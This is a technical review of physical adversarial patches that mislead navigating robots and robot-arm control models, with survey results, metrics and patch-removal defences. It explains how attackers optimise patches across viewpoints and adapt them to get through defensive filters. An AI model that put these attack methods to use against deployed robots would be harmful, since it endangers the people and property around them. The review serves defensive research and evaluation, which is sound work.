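# Defending navigating robots against physical adversarial patches

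## How a printed patch misleads a navigating robot

Embodied navigation is the task of finding the way to a goal in an unfamiliar place by looking, deciding and moving. The navigator may be a physical robot or a simulated agent in a digital copy of a building. The goal may be an object ("find a chair"), a spot shown in a photograph, or the end of a route described in words. Most current systems use neural networks to interpret the camera image. An attacker can compute an input that makes these networks give a wrong answer with high confidence, a weakness researchers have studied for over a decade. An adversarial patch is such an input in physical form, and an ordinary colour printer can produce one. It is a visible pattern, limited to one region of a scene, whose colours an attacker has computed to make a vision model misread what is there.

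When a patch causes a navigating robot to mislabel an image, the robot acts on the wrong label, ends up in a different place, and takes its next picture from there. In a program that only sorts photographs, a patch causes one wrong label.

### The navigation loop

A navigating robot repeats four steps. It takes an image, updates a map or some other memory, chooses an action, and moves. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, write the choice of action as a policy

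$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \mathcal{I}),$$

a rule that picks the action $a_t$ at step $t$ from all the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $\mathcal{I}$. The action moves the robot to a new position, and the new position determines the next observation. The run ends when the policy outputs a stop action or the steps run out. In the standard simulated test of object search, as Lee, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *RTNav*, describe it, the agent receives a colour image with depth, its position, its compass heading and the name of the target. It then picks one of six actions (move forward, turn left, turn right, look up, look down, stop), and it has 500 steps in all.

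Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Each action changes the next observation, so one error can lead to others. If a patch hides a sofa at step 40 and the robot turns into the corridor, it sees the corridor from step 41 on. The patch may be out of view by then, but the robot is still on the route that the patch caused. Errors can also last in memory, since a false entry in the map stays until something corrects it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the same chain for robots in general, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

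Designers build the loop in two main ways. A modular system, such as the recent RTNav, splits it into separate programs. An object detector scans the camera stream about 15 times a second and proposes places where the target might be. A larger vision-language model, which takes images and text together, checks each proposal. A mapping module keeps a flat map of obstacles, explored areas and confirmed targets, a planner picks which edge of the explored area to visit next, and a controller drives there. For speed, the larger model checks for the target only when the detector has proposed something, so a patch that hides the target from the detector also prevents the second check. The target then never reaches the map, and the robot goes on exploring. A patch that creates a false target would have to deceive both the detector and the larger model.

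An end-to-end system uses one network to turn images directly into actions. If the network also takes a written instruction, it is a vision-language-action model. End-to-end systems have no separate detector whose output an engineer could inspect or replace, so a defender can intervene only on the image before it enters the network, the signals inside the network, or the action that comes out.

It isn't clear which design copes better with a patch. *OVSegDT* (2025) argues against maps because detection and position errors compound in a map-based pipeline and hurt its real-world performance. In real-robot trials by Wang, Sheng and colleagues across ten scenes, however, an end-to-end system with only a colour camera reached its goal in 22% of runs, down from 61% in simulation, while a system with a separate waypoint planner and low-level controller succeeded in 51%. The trials compared particular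 systems under ordinary conditions, so they don't establish how the two designs behave under attack. They do show that success rates in simulation, where most navigation research takes place, can be much higher than in the real world.

### How an attacker computes a patch

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the basic recipe, which in slightly simpler notation is

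$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta .$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the attacker's pattern. The mask $m$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can choose any colours inside the patch but can't change the rest of the image. Earlier attacks instead altered every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, which requires access to the camera feed. A patch is visible, but an attacker can place one with access only to the room.

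In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed that a printed patch can mislead an image classifier. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They argue that a classifier must pick one label for a picture of several things, so it learns to find the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

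A robot sees the patch from many positions, so the attacker has to optimise over positions too. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, state the objective in this form:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(A(p, o_i; s_i)),\, y\big).$$

The patch is $p$. The camera state $s_i$ is the camera's position and direction, and $o_i$ is the image it would take from there. The function $A$ projects the patch into that image, so the patch looks smaller from far away and slanted from the side. The vision model is $f$, the correct answer is $y$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathbb{E}_{s_i}$ is the average over camera states, so the attacker is looking for the pattern that makes the model as wrong as possible on average.

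The attacker usually optimises the patch by gradient ascent. A program draws a batch of camera positions, renders the patch into each view and runs the model. It then calculates which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would raise the average loss, makes all those changes at once and repeats the process with new camera positions. The model's parameters stay fixed. This is an untargeted attack, which aims for any error. In a targeted attack, the program instead maximises the probability of a particular wrong answer. In object search, the simplest error to aim for is the detector's failure to report the object the robot is looking for.

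A patch optimised for a single view can use fine detail that lines up with the pixels of that one image. When the camera moves to the side, the detail shrinks, shears or blurs into its neighbours, and the patch stops working. If the optimiser instead averages over hundreds of views, detail that helps in only one of them adds little to the average, so theptimised patch keeps structure that still affects the network when it is smaller, tilted or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this technique, called Expectation Over Transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle, then took 100 photographs of the turtle from varied viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2.

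Averaging doesn't make a patch work from everywhere. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, printed patches for seven everyday objects, among them a stop sign, a laptop and a binder, and took about 305 photographs per object from different positions. Each patch aimed at one chosen wrong label from an image classifier, and over all the photographs the attack succeeded 45.26% of the time. The rate depended heavily on where the camera stood:

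| Distance | Under 15° off head-on | 15° to 45° | Beyond 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Beyond 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

The patch's effect falls sharply with viewing angle at close range but not between one and three metres, so a defender cannot rely on patches failing from the side. In digital reconstructions of other scenes, Yuan and Zhang also computed patches without the averaging step, and these had almost no effect away from the view the attacker had optimised for. Averaging over changes in geometry (rotation, scale, perspective) gave most of the improvement, while averaging over blur or camera noise alone gave almost none.

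They also tested a common shortcut, which is to warp a patch digitally and paste it into an image. For close views beyond 45 degrees, the shortcut gave a predicted success rate of 59.85%, but the rate in real photographs was 0.19%. Tests that use only pasted patches may therefore measure a defence against patches that no camera would record.

### What the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows

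A threat model defines what an attacker can do. With physical patches, the attacker can change the scene but not the robot. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) attacked a simulated robot searching homes for household objects. Their attacker can modify the robot's surroundings but not its model. That excludes backdoors, where the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, and tampering with the camera feed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which covers attacks against vision-language-action models, allows the attacker to place a single patch in the robot's field of view, but not to alter the model's parameters, the training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

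The patch can be conspicuous. Brown and colleagues point out that a person who notices it may mistake it for art, and many systems run without anyone checking each image.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model, regardless of whether they have access to the room. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including the gradients needed for the optimisation above. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or has no contact with it and computes the patch on other models, hoping it will transfer. The black-box attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* can submit images and instructions and observe the actions that the policy predicts. White-box access is plausible because many robots run on vision models that anyone can download. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that patches transferred to black-box targets in tests with five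 control models on simulated robot-arm tasks. Moving the same patch next to a different object redirected the disruption to that object with no new computation. Printed copies also disrupted a real robot. These were manipulation tasks, where the camera typically stays close to the workspace, so patches may not transfer as easily to a robot crossing a building.

For judging defences, the case that matters most is the adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to defeat it. The change to the mathematics is small. If the defence is a filter $D$ that cleans each image before the model receives it, the attacker optimises through the filter:

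$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(D(A(p, o_i; s_i))),\, y\big).$$

The result is a patch that gets through $D$ and misleads $f$, if such a patch exists and the optimiser can find it. Papers on defences sometimes confuse white-box attacks with adaptive ones. An attacker may know every parameter of the robot's detector but nothing about the filter in front of it. A test against that attacker is a white-box test of the detector, but it shows very little about how well the filter would work against attackers who know it is there. According to Yang and colleagues, the general weakness of passive defences, which work only on the images the robot happens to receive, is that they rely on assumptions about the attacker's behaviour that an adaptive attacker violates.

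### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack causes the intended error, but studies can define an attempt differently. Chen and colleagues count camera viewpoints, and the attack succeeds at a viewpoint if the detector misses the object from there. Yuan and Zhang count photographs within a range of distances and angles. Others could count whole runs. Rates based on different units are not comparable, and a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Models also fail without a patch, particularly on difficult views, so for the attacks where this matters, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate on clean images from the success rate.

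Navigation success rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended counting a run as a success only if the robot signals that it has arrived, so that it can't succeed by passing the goal by chance. Under that rule, a patch can make a run fail even when the robot drives right up to the target, because if the detector doesn't report the object, nothing prompts the robot to stop and signal its arrival.

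A high attack success rate per view does not necessarily mean a large loss in navigation performance. Suppose a detector misses the patched target in 90% of frames, and the robot has the target in view for 30 frames but needs to detect it only once. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the target in every frame would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike and misses cluster, but it can still be far below 90%. A patch with a low success rate per view can also cause a large loss in navigation performance if one wrong detection at the wrong moment ends the run.

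The third measure is SPL, or success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues proposed as the main yardstick for navigation:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}, \qquad q_j = S_j \cdot \min\big(1,\; L_j / P_j\big).$$

$N$ is the number of runs and $q_j$ is the score of run $j$. $S_j$ is 1 if run $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L_j$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $P_j$ is the length of the path the robot took. For example, suppose a robot makes four runs, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It succeeds twice by the shortest path, succeeds once after 20 metres, and fails once. Its success rate is 75% and its SPL is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$. If a patch in the scene causes detours, so that all three successful runs take 20 metres, the success rate is still 75% but SPL drops to $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.375$.

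SPL omits two things that matter especially for defences. It does not penalise a robot for turning on the spot, as *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes, so a defence can make the robot stop and look around without a penalty. It also ignores time. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual simulators pause while the agent computes, so a slow defence isn't penalised there either. On a real robot, a slow defence adds to the latency, the time between capturing an image and acting on it. Lee and colleagues therefore also report success weighted by completion time, which replaces the two path lengths in the SPL formula with the time the shortest path would take at full speed and the time the robot took.

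### Few defences built for navigation

Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, surveyed attacks, defences and evaluation methods for navigating robots and found that research on physical defences, including patch defences, "remains limited". They add that existing methods often come from other tasks and may not suit real-time decisions and continuous interaction with a changing environment. Only three of the six representative defences in their table address physical attacks. Two of these remove or detect patches in images and were not designed for robots. The third moves the camera to gather more views, and the survey presents it as a defence for embodied navigation. That description is a stretch, because Yang and colleagues, who developed the method further, list its applications as object classification, face recognition and object detection for driving, none of which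 requires a robot to reach a goal.

The two demands that Wang, Hu and Mu single out, speed and continuous interaction, both matter more on a robot than on still photographs. A defence for still photographs can take a second per image, but a moving robot travels some distance in that second. Continuous interaction is the subtler problem. In a test on a fixed set of photographs, the next image is the same whatever the defence did to the last one, but if a defence on a robot wrongly erases a doorway, the robot goes another way and every later image changes. An error rate measured on a fixed set therefore can't be assumed to hold for a run. It could be too high or too low, since the robot may get a second look at whatever it misread or may never come back to it.

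Researchers have so far proposed six kinds of defence. The first erases the patch from each camera image, and the second trains the detector to recognise patches. The third moves the camera to get more views. The fourth comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the output. The fifth repairs the input or the internal signals of the control model, and the sixth checks the camera images against the robot's own motion and other sensors.

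## An attack on robots searching a home for objects

Judging a defence for navigation requires an attack that has been tried on a navigating agent, and few exist. Most published patches target a classifier or detector that works on separate images. Chen and colleagues instead put patches on household objects in simulated homes and sent an agent to find those objects. They measured how often the detector missed a patched object in a single view and how often the whole search failed. With a patch on the television, the detector missed it in 98.35% of views, yet 60% of the searches for it still succeeded.

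### The agent and its task

Chen and colleagues ran their tests in Habitat, a simulator for robots that move through buildings, using homes from HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real houses. They followed the set-up of AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022), a public contest in object search with six kinds of target: chair, sofa, potted plant, bed, toilet and television. To succeed, the agent must stop within a metre of a target, at a spot where it could see the object by turning or tilting the camera. Any object of the right kind counts, so an agent that finds a second, unpatched television in another room also succeeds.

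*PEANUT* (Zhai and Wang, 2022) describes the modular agent that Chen and colleagues attacked. At each step, a detector, Mask R-CNN, marks which pixels belong to which kind of object, and the depth camera gives the distance to each pixel, so the agent can place the labels on a flat map of the home. A second network uses this map to estimate where in the unexplored part the target is likely to be. The agent heads for a likely spot, favoring nearby ones, and updates the estimate every ten steps. In one run that Zhai and Wang illustrate, the agent first detected the toilet at step 49 and stopped beside it at step 61.

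The second network never receives the camera image, so a patch can affect the agent only through the detector's labels. A patched sofa still appears on the map as an obstacle, because the patch doesn't change its shape, but the map doesn't label it as a sofa.

Detection errors cause many of this agent's failures even without an attacker. In 500 runs, Zhai and Wang measured a success rate of 63.8%. When they replaced the detector's output for the targets with the correct labels, the rate rose to 75.6%, which removes about a third of the failures.

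### Choosing the views, then the texture, then the opacity

Chen and colleagues' attacker averages over many camera positions, as in the general objective for patches, but chooses the positions in a new way. They placed virtual cameras on circles of different sizes around the object, all facing it, and kept only the positions from which the detector recognised the clean object with enough confidence. Including a view from which the detector already misses the object would waste effort, because there is no detection for the patch to prevent.

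This procedure makes each patch for one object in one home. The attacker needs the detector's parameters and a three-dimensional model of the scene, which makes this a strong white-box attack. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. For example, the patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* doesn't need a texture made for a particular object.

Each point of Chen and colleagues' patch has a colour and an opacity, which sets how much of the surface underneath shows through. The texture mainly serves to mislead the detector, while the opacity mainly makes the patch less noticeable to people. They argue that these aims can conflict when both are optimised at once, especially early on, when a strong texture may end up with a poor opacity and stand out. They therefore first found a texture at one uniform opacity, then kept that texture and adjusted the opacity point by point.

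In tests on views of a television, the detector missed the clean television in 19.01% of views and one with a random pattern on it in 29.75%. A texture optimised for a single view raised the miss rate to 74.38%, and one optimised for 20 views raised it to 89.26%. The opacity stage raised it further, to 98.35%. That stage improved the attack as well as the camouflage because it used the same objective as the first stage.

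The attack fails if the patch is too faint. At a uniform opacity of 20%, which makes the patch nearly invisible, the detector missed the television in 22.31% of views with the optimised texture and 24.79% with a random one, so optimising the texture did not help. At 60% opacity, the detector missed the television in 90.91% of views with the optimised texture.

### Results over whole runs

The table gives the results by target, with SPL on a scale from 0 to 100.

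| Target | Success, no patch | Success, patch | SPL, no patch | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.00% | 60.00% | 63.03 | 14.81 |
| Plant | 93.75% | 62.50% | 26.60 | 7.98 |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 55.83 | 46.44 |
| Chair | 100.00% | 83.33% | 65.18 | 47.12 |
| Sofa | 100.00% | 78.57% | 57.28 | 42.19 |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 56.25% | 43.32 | 27.42 |
| Average | 94.85% | 72.46% | 51.87 | 30.99 |

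SPL fell for every target, including the bed, whose success rate didn't change. So the patch made the agent travel farther even when it still reached the target. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the success rate for the bed didn't fall. A bed is large, so the patch may have left enough of it uncovered for the detector to recognize, or the home may have had another bed.

Chen and colleagues state that they ran 100 test episodes per category, but 100 runs can only give whole-number percentages, and some of the reported success rates are not whole numbers. A rate of 93.75% fits 15 successes in 16 runs, 94.11% fits 16 in 17, and 78.57% fits 11 in 14. Most likely, 100 is roughly the total over all six categories, with around 14 to 17 runs in most of them. The 25-point drop for the toilet would then be from 13 successes in 16 runs to 9 in 16. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance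 alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

The average drop of 22 points is more reliable. With about 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the patches almost certainly did harm in these homes. But Chen and colleagues used one randomly chosen home per category, six in all, and positioned each patch by hand, so the experiment can't show that beds in general are hard to hide.

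These homes were also easy for the agent. Without a patch, it succeeded 94.85% of the time, compared with 64% in Zhai and Wang's results on the contest's test homes. Chen and colleagues attribute the high rate to controlled settings. A patch might do more harm to an agent that already fails often, or less harm if many of those failures have nothing to do with detection. Chen and colleagues ran no trials on a physical robot.

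### Why the agent still finds the television

The agent needs to detect the television only once, because the label then stays on its map. If the detector recognises the object in a fraction $d$ of views, and the views are independent, the chance of at least one detection in $n$ views is

$$1-(1-d)^n .$$

For the patched television, $d$ is 1.65%, so 55 independent views would give a 60% chance of finding it. A run allows 500 steps, so the robot could conceivably get 55 useful views.

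A rival attack in the same experiment fits this account. Chen and colleagues compared their patch with a camouflage that changes the texture of the whole object. The camouflage hid the television in 85.12% of views, which sounds nearly as bad, but it left the detector about nine times as many successful views as the patch did. With $n = 55$ the formula predicts that the agent would almost always find the camouflaged television, and it did so in 100% of runs. (For the plant the order was reversed. Camouflage cut success to 37.50%, well below the 62.50% with the patch.)

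Repeated views may not explain the whole gap, since successive views are not really independent. The agent may also have found a different television. Dividing the SPL of 14.81 by the success rate gives an average path efficiency of about 0.25 for successful searches, against 0.63 without the patch. A typical successful run was therefore about four times as long as it needed to be, which is consistent with either a late detection or a trip to another room.

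Chen and colleagues also optimised the patch in one renderer, Mitsuba, but tested navigation in another, Habitat, which can't display transparent materials. The patch therefore looked different to the agent and may have worked less well. They don't report how often the detector missed the television along the agent's actual routes, a figure that would distinguish between these explanations.

The paper describes 100 unseen test views, but its success rates across views fit a total of 121 (98.35% is 119 out of 121), so the count may include the 20 views used for the optimisation. This makes little difference, because even if the patch succeeded in all 20 of those, it still succeeded in 99 of the remaining 101.

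I take the gap to be mostly good news for defenders, with the caveats above.

 

A defence can help this kind of search without restoring detection in every frame. By the same formula, raising the detection rate from 1.65% to 10% of views would lift the chance of finding the television from 60% to over 99%. Clustered misses would shrink that gain, but a defence that performs poorly on separate images could still make most searches succeed. The baseline for any defence should also be the undefended agent's 60% chance of finding the television, rather than the 1.65% of views in which its detector works.

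The same memory would help an attacker who wants the agent to see a television that isn't there, since a single false detection could put it on the map. Chen and colleagues tested only patches that hide objects. An agent could require several frames to agree before it accepts a detection. That would make it harder to plant false objects, but it would also help an attacker hide real ones.

### Objects that draw the robot in

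More views help only if some of them are free of the attack. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that keeps itself in the camera's view. It targets a control model that guides a robot gripper towards a soup can using a camera on the wrist, so the view changes with every movement, as it does in navigation. The attacker places a mustard bottle nearby, with a computed texture covering its whole surface.

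They compared two aims for the texture. One version only pushed the gripper's movements away from normal. In simulation, the gripper failed to reach the can in 15.20% of runs, as closed-loop control let it recover once the bottle left the view. The other version steered the gripper towards the bottle, and the failure rate rose to 81.76%. Here the closed loop reinforced the attack, because the bottle stayed more firmly in view as the gripper approached it.

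A textured object also works better than a flat patch when seen from the side. In 500 simulated runs per setting, with both attacks optimised in the same way, the flat patch drew the gripper to itself in 73% of runs and the textured object in 78% when the viewing angle was within 10 degrees of head-on. Between 60 and 70 degrees, the rates were 15% and 40%. A defence that relies on finding an angle from which the pattern fails is therefore less likely to find one against a textured object.

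The attack also worked on a physical Fetch robot. In 30 trials for each combination of two objects and two settings, the robot failed to reach its goal in 60% to 77% of trials and went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73%. Reaching for a can less than a metre away is a much shorter task than crossing a house. The mechanism could carry over to a robot that drives towards what it sees, but these trials don't test that.

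### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Computed patches often look like coloured noise, which can help people and software spot them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes DURA, an attack that largely avoids this look by searching for the patch inside a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. The resulting patch stays close to a natural image while steering a robot arm towards a chosen action.

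In simulated tasks, the arm, controlled by the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch. An ordinary picture in the same place raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so an unfamiliar image can cause some failures even when it isn't designed as an attack. The DURA patch raised the rate to 100% with white-box access and 86.0% with black-box access. The black-box version takes many queries, about 200,000 per patch in the standard setting, though a quarter of that number was enough to produce a high failure rate.

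Simple image cleaning barely helped. The arm still failed in 90% of runs under the heaviest JPEG compression tested, and in at least 98% with fewer colour levels or added noise. In a test with a fixed camera, a printed patch stopped a physical Franka arm from putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the experimenters removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

How far this threat extends to navigation may depend on how much of the camera image the patch fills. In one set of white-box simulations, the failure rate was modest when the patch filled 1% of the image or less, but reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. For the camera in Zhai and Wang's tests, a 30-centimetre square seen head-on fills about 0.5% of the image from three metres away, 2% from 1.5 metres, and 4.4% from one metre. If the same thresholds held for a navigating robot, a patch of that size would matter mainly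 at close range. However, a different model could be more or less sensitive, and an attacker can print a larger patch.

### Disturbances of the whole image

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a navigating agent by adding one smooth, haze-like pattern to every frame it receives, rather than using a patch. This requires control of the camera feed, so it is outside the threat model of a patch on a wall, although the pattern resembles fog or dust on the lens. The attacker needs only the agent's action probabilities and the outcome of each run, not gradients.

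Li, Jiang and colleagues tested agents that follow written route instructions in simulated buildings, and measured the share of instructions that an agent completed on clean images but failed under attack. The rate was 49.70% for HAMT, a navigation model trained for the task. For MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose model to choose each move, it was 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. The attack tunes its pattern for each instruction over up to 20 rounds, with ten candidates per round. An attacker in a real building would rarely be able to replay a route that often. If the general-purpose models' answers vary from run to run, picking the worst of many tries would also count some ordinary failures as attack successes.

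In one comparison, a plain black rectangle in the camera view, positioned to do the most harm, made HAMT fail on 38.74% of the instructions it had completed before. The rectangle contains no adversarial pattern, so losing part of the image can be enough to make this agent fail. The effect on MapGPT was smaller, at 17.78% and 27.40%.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes a black-box attack that alters the indoor lighting and switches lights on and off at chosen moments, and reports a significant loss of performance in instruction-following agents. Because lighting can change the whole image, a patch remover has no region to erase.

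### Mapping where a patch works

Yuan and Zhang address a question that a single success rate leaves open, namely from where a given patch works. They define its operational envelope as

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is one viewing condition (the camera's direction, its position relative to the object, and its zoom), $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition. To estimate the envelope, they photograph a real scene, rebuild it as a digital model, attach the patch to the object in the model, and render 2,457 views.

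Across all matched views in Yuan and Zhang's physical tests, the attack's success rate was 45.96% in renderings and 45.26% in real photographs. But for head-on views from more than three metres, the rate was 42.17% in renderings and only 24.70% in photographs, so the renderings overstate the danger of distant patches. They therefore base their main conclusions on near and middle distances.

They then applied the method to 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and angles. Two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, failed to detect the same objects under different conditions, so an envelope measured for one detector doesn't apply to another. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

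Homes restrict the approach in a similar way, since a robot can enter a room only through its doors. The same patch on a television could be a serious threat from one doorway and a minor one from another. Yuan and Zhang tested classifiers and detectors, not robots on a route, but their method could be used to count the views along a robot's likely paths that lie outside the envelope, where the detector still has a chance to recognise the object. Chen and colleagues' experiment lacks this count.

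## Finding and erasing the patch in each camera frame

Chen and colleagues' patch changed only one region of the image, so an obvious remedy is to find that region and erase it before the detector runs. A program marks pixels that may belong to a patch, then fills them with black, an average colour or generated imagery that continues the surroundings. An engineer could add such a filter to an existing system without changing or retraining the robot's vision model.

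Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, measured the best accuracy that erasing a patch can restore. Their image classifier was right on 81.62% of clean photographs, and on 14.35% once a patch covered 2% of each image. When they erased exactly the right pixels, accuracy returned to 81.42%, so nearly all the difficulty with small patches is in finding them. On aerial images with patches covering 9%, perfect erasure gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 92.9% on clean images, presumably because a large patch also covers things the classifier needs.

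The tests in this section used still photographs or separate video frames, mostly of people. None involved a navigating robot, either in simulation or in a real building.

### From trained patch finders to general signs of a patch

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to outline patches. Their method, SAC, learned from 55,000 images with computed patches, and then from patches computed to evade the outlining network itself. Because an outline may have gaps, a second step completes it. If the attacker uses square patches, the program tries every square $M_s$ of the permitted sizes and adds it to the mask whenever

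$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, M_s)}{s^2} \le \gamma .$$

Here $\hat M$ is the network's outline, $s$ is the side of the square in pixels, and $d_H$ is the number of pixels where the two masks differ. If the outline is within the tolerance $\gamma$ of the true patch, the final mask is certain to cover the whole patch. If the network misses the patch altogether, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut the score from 49.0 to 14.4, and SAC raised it to 45.0.

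PatchZero also uses a trained network, which classifies each pixel separately and fills those it identifies as part of a patch with the average colour. Xu and colleagues tested it against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The yes-or-no decision at each pixel blocks the gradients this attacker needs, so the attacker replaced it with a smooth curve when calculating gradients and otherwise used the real decision. Under one type of attack, accuracy was 75.60% when the attacker ignored the defence and 55.46% when the attacker adapted to it, even though Xu and colleagues had trained the network on adaptive patches.

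A network trained on known patches may fail on new ones. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two properties that all patches share. The first is semantic independence, which means that a patch's surroundings give no information about its content. PAD estimates this by sliding a window over the image and comparing it with the four neighbouring windows. The second is spatial heterogeneity, which means that the patch differs in image quality from the rest of the picture. To detect this, PAD recompresses the image at various settings and measures how much each region changes, since regions with different compression histories change by different amounts.

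PAD combines the two measurements into a heat map and matches the hottest areas with outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program that divides an image into regions without labeling them. It then blacks out any region with more than half its area marked as hot. On photographs of pedestrians, one natural-looking patch cut average precision to 47.66. SAC, which was not trained on such patches, raised precision to only 48.00, while PAD raised it to 83.23.

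Heterogeneity is a better clue in edited photographs than in a real room. A digitally pasted patch has its own compression history, but a printed patch is filmed through the same lens and compressed in the same way as the wall behind it. A robot faces only printed patches if its camera feed is secure. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that heterogeneity may be a weaker signal for printed patches, and report that semantic independence then works better.

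### How Adversarial Patch EXterminator works

In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (USENIX Security 2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues extend PAD's approach to patches that are tiny, irregular or similar in colour to the background. They argue that the statistics of such a patch get lost among those of the rest of a large image, so their method, APEX, first cuts the image into smaller pieces.

APEX chooses the pieces by running the object detector with a lower confidence threshold than usual. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and engineers normally discard boxes below about 0.5. A patch that hides a person pushes the score below that threshold, but Wang and colleagues argue that it can't push the score down to about 0.1. APEX keeps every box above 0.1 for the kind of object it protects, merges overlapping boxes and crops the image to them. In a preliminary test, this threshold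 captured 96.84% of the people in the pedestrian photographs but only 80.88% of those in COCO, and the later steps can't help people who have no box.

APEX then makes two heat maps of each crop. One starts from a blurred copy, because blurring weakens fine natural texture while a computed patch often keeps strong blocks of colour. For each pair of neighbouring blocks $P$ and $Q$, APEX calculates their mutual information,

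$$I(P;Q)=\sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)},$$

where $p(u,v)$ is how often grey level $u$ in one block coincides with grey level $v$ at the same position in the other. The result is zero if knowing one block says nothing about the other. The second map marks places where the direction or strength of edges changes abruptly, which helps when a patch has the same colours as its background but a sharp or irregular border.

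APEX averages the two maps, keeps the hottest 15% of pixels and removes small isolated specks. The remaining pixels, $B$, show roughly where the patch is but not its outline, so APEX takes the outlines from SAM. It treats a region $M_k$ as a patch if

$$\frac{|M_k \cap B|}{|M_k|} > 0.7,$$

that is, if more than 70% of the region is hot. Every crop has a hottest 15%, whether or not it contains a patch. In a clean image, only the removal of specks and the 70% rule stop APEX from erasing something.

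Finally, APEX enlarges the mask slightly and passes it to LaMa, an existing program that fills holes in photographs by continuing the surrounding structure. Wang and colleagues preferred LaMa to a diffusion model because it is faster and less likely to add objects that aren't there.

Tests with parts of APEX switched off show what each part contributes. Without the blurred map, the share of ordinary noise-like patches that APEX located fell from 82.42% to 61.90%. Without the edge map, the share rose to 93.72%, but wrongly marked areas appeared in 23.97% of images instead of 5.63%, so the edge map mainly keeps APEX from marking areas outside the patch.

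### Results in photographs and with printed patches

The table gives average precision for the detector YOLOv3 under four attacks, with and without a defence.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (noise-like) | 38.51 | 76.28 | 88.23 | 90.23 |
| T-SEA (noise-like) | 24.29 | 71.43 | 81.75 | 82.28 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 22.52 | 45.63 | 65.38 | 78.62 |
| LAP (flower-shaped) | 15.67 | 47.75 | 60.23 | 76.84 |

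APEX's advantage over PAD is small for noise-like patches and large for natural-looking ones, but PAD sometimes does better. With the YOLOv4 detector, for example, PAD scored 78.08 against T-SEA, while APEX scored 76.57.

Wang and colleagues found that SAC located only 1.42% of the flower-shaped patches, yet the table shows it raising average precision by 32 points. SAC may have masked pieces too small to count as a located patch, but that would hardly explain such a large gain.

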